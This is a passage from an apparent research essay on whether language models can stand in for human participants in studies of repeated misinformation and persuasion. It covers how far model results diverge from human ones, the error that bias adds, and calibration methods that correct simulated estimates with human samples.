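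0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

More repetition didn't seem to make people change their views more, either. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views changed no more, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of change. But in the ten-round debates between copies of Qwen3, changes of position kept accumulating.

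A simulation that places every message in the model's context ensures that the simulated person receives it. This skips the step at which much of the real campaign failed. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) partly addresses this by letting models choose which sources to follow, as people did in the matching human experiment.

Forgetting is harder to imitate. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. A conversation in a simulated participant's context doesn't fade by itself. A researcher could replace it with a summary that gets vaguer each week, but the rate of forgetting would then be an assumption, not a result.

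### One false post and two simulated audiences

Suppose a social media company is deciding whether to show each user a post only once, because false posts might become more believable by the fifth time someone sees them. It tests this on two simulated audiences, one made with Gemma-3-4b and one with GPT-5-nano.

Bouleimen and colleagues' results for these models give an idea of what the company would find. They compared five showings with none, so the effect of a single showing has to come from an assumption. If the models follow the logarithmic curve that Hassan and Barber found in people, one showing has

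ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 39%

of the effect of five, and the other four showings add the remaining 61%. The table applies this to the models' ratings on the seven-point scale. The human figure comes from Hassan and Barber's first experiment, converted from six points to seven.

| Change from one showing to five | Gemma-3-4b | GPT-5-nano | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.60 | −0.03 | +0.26 |
| Interest | +0.05 | −0.16 | – |

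If the company used Gemma, it would conclude that repetition makes false posts considerably more believable, and would introduce the limit. If it used GPT-5-nano, it would find no effect on belief (the −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero) and would see users lose interest in a post after seeing it repeatedly. The limit would then look slightly harmful, because it would keep users interested in false posts. The choice of model alone would lead the company to opposite decisions about the same post.

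Simulating more users would not help. The expected squared error of a simulated estimate is

bias² + variance / N

where N is the number of simulated users. More users shrink the second term, but the first stays the same. If the human figure is right, Gemma overstates the effect by 0.34 points with a thousand users or a million. The larger simulation would only make the company more confident in the wrong number.

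The two models average 0.29, which happens to be close to the human figure. But the company could know this only by asking people, and another pair of models might have had a quite different average. The human figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from trivia that people rated a week later. Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Gemma as the closest match to people for simulations of misinformation, though they tested only models.

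Moore and colleagues found a reversal of this kind without any assumptions about curves. They tested six persuaders, five strong language models and the one that only restates its claim, on all three kinds of simulated participant. Restatement ranked first with one of the prompted models, second with the other, and last with the Bayesian network. Training a persuader on the prompted model with which restatement ranked first might teach it to repeat itself, while training it on the network would teach it to use other strategies.

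### Checks that make a simulation useful

Good evidence supports using language models to simulate people. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. In another project, researchers used long interviews to build simulations of 1,000 individuals. The simulations matched each person's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the person did when retaking it two weeks later.

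But in the comparison of 156 experiments, the models also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulation that shows an effect in almost every experiment will also show one in most of the experiments where the effect is real.

Hullman and colleagues also report correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between the sizes of simulated and human effects in two large sets of experiments. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be just as high if every simulated effect were eight times too large, as GPT-3's reaction to blaming immigrants was. Correlations like these are enough for choosing the three most promising of 50 messages to test on people, but not for estimating how much a false post will change belief.

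Simulations can help researchers choose what to test next, which Hullman and colleagues call *simulate-then-validate*. This is probably the easiest use to defend, because a mistake wastes some effort but doesn't become a finding about people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants this way, checking their written reasoning for signs that different groups might interpret a survey question differently before real people answer it. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments that a policymaker might otherwise overlook. Their simulated citizens nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over three rounds, but nobody has yet checked whether real citizens would give the same reasons.

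The reverse order, *validate-then-simulate*, is riskier. A researcher shows that a model matches people in one experiment, then trusts it in related experiments that have no human data. GPT-3 matched people on the illusory truth effect, but that would have been a poor reason to trust it about who is most susceptible to populist news.

A safer approach is *statistical calibration*, which uses a human sample to correct the simulated one. In its simplest form, the estimate is

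simulated effect in the large sample + (human effect − simulated effect) in the small sample

For example, suppose that 10,000 simulated users show an increase in belief of 0.60 points between one showing and five. The company then runs the study on 400 real people and finds an increase of 0.25, while simulated versions of the same 400 show 0.58. The corrected estimate is

0.60 + (0.25 − 0.58) = 0.27

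The correction removes the model's average error as long as the 400 people are a fair sample of the population the company cares about, but it may not save much money. Even with unlimited simulated users and the best possible weighting of their answers, the number of people needed falls only by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number by 25%, and a correlation of 0.2, about what GPT-5.5 had with the ChangeMyView posters, would reduce it by 4%.

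*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) would allow simulated estimates only after calibration and a test of equivalence. For this test, the researcher sets a tolerable error in advance, say 0.1 points, and then has to show that the simulated and human effects differ by no more than that. This is much more demanding than finding no significant difference, which can easily result from a small human sample. The paper would approve a model that passes only for the averages tested, not for predictions about individuals, so a model could pass even if nearly all its simulated people gave the same answer.

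All these checks require showing the post to some people, so simulation reduces the ethical problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers can reduce it further by correcting false claims afterwards, or by using obscure true statements, as Hassan and Barber did. Researchers studying what people believe a week later must also still wait a week to test the human sample.
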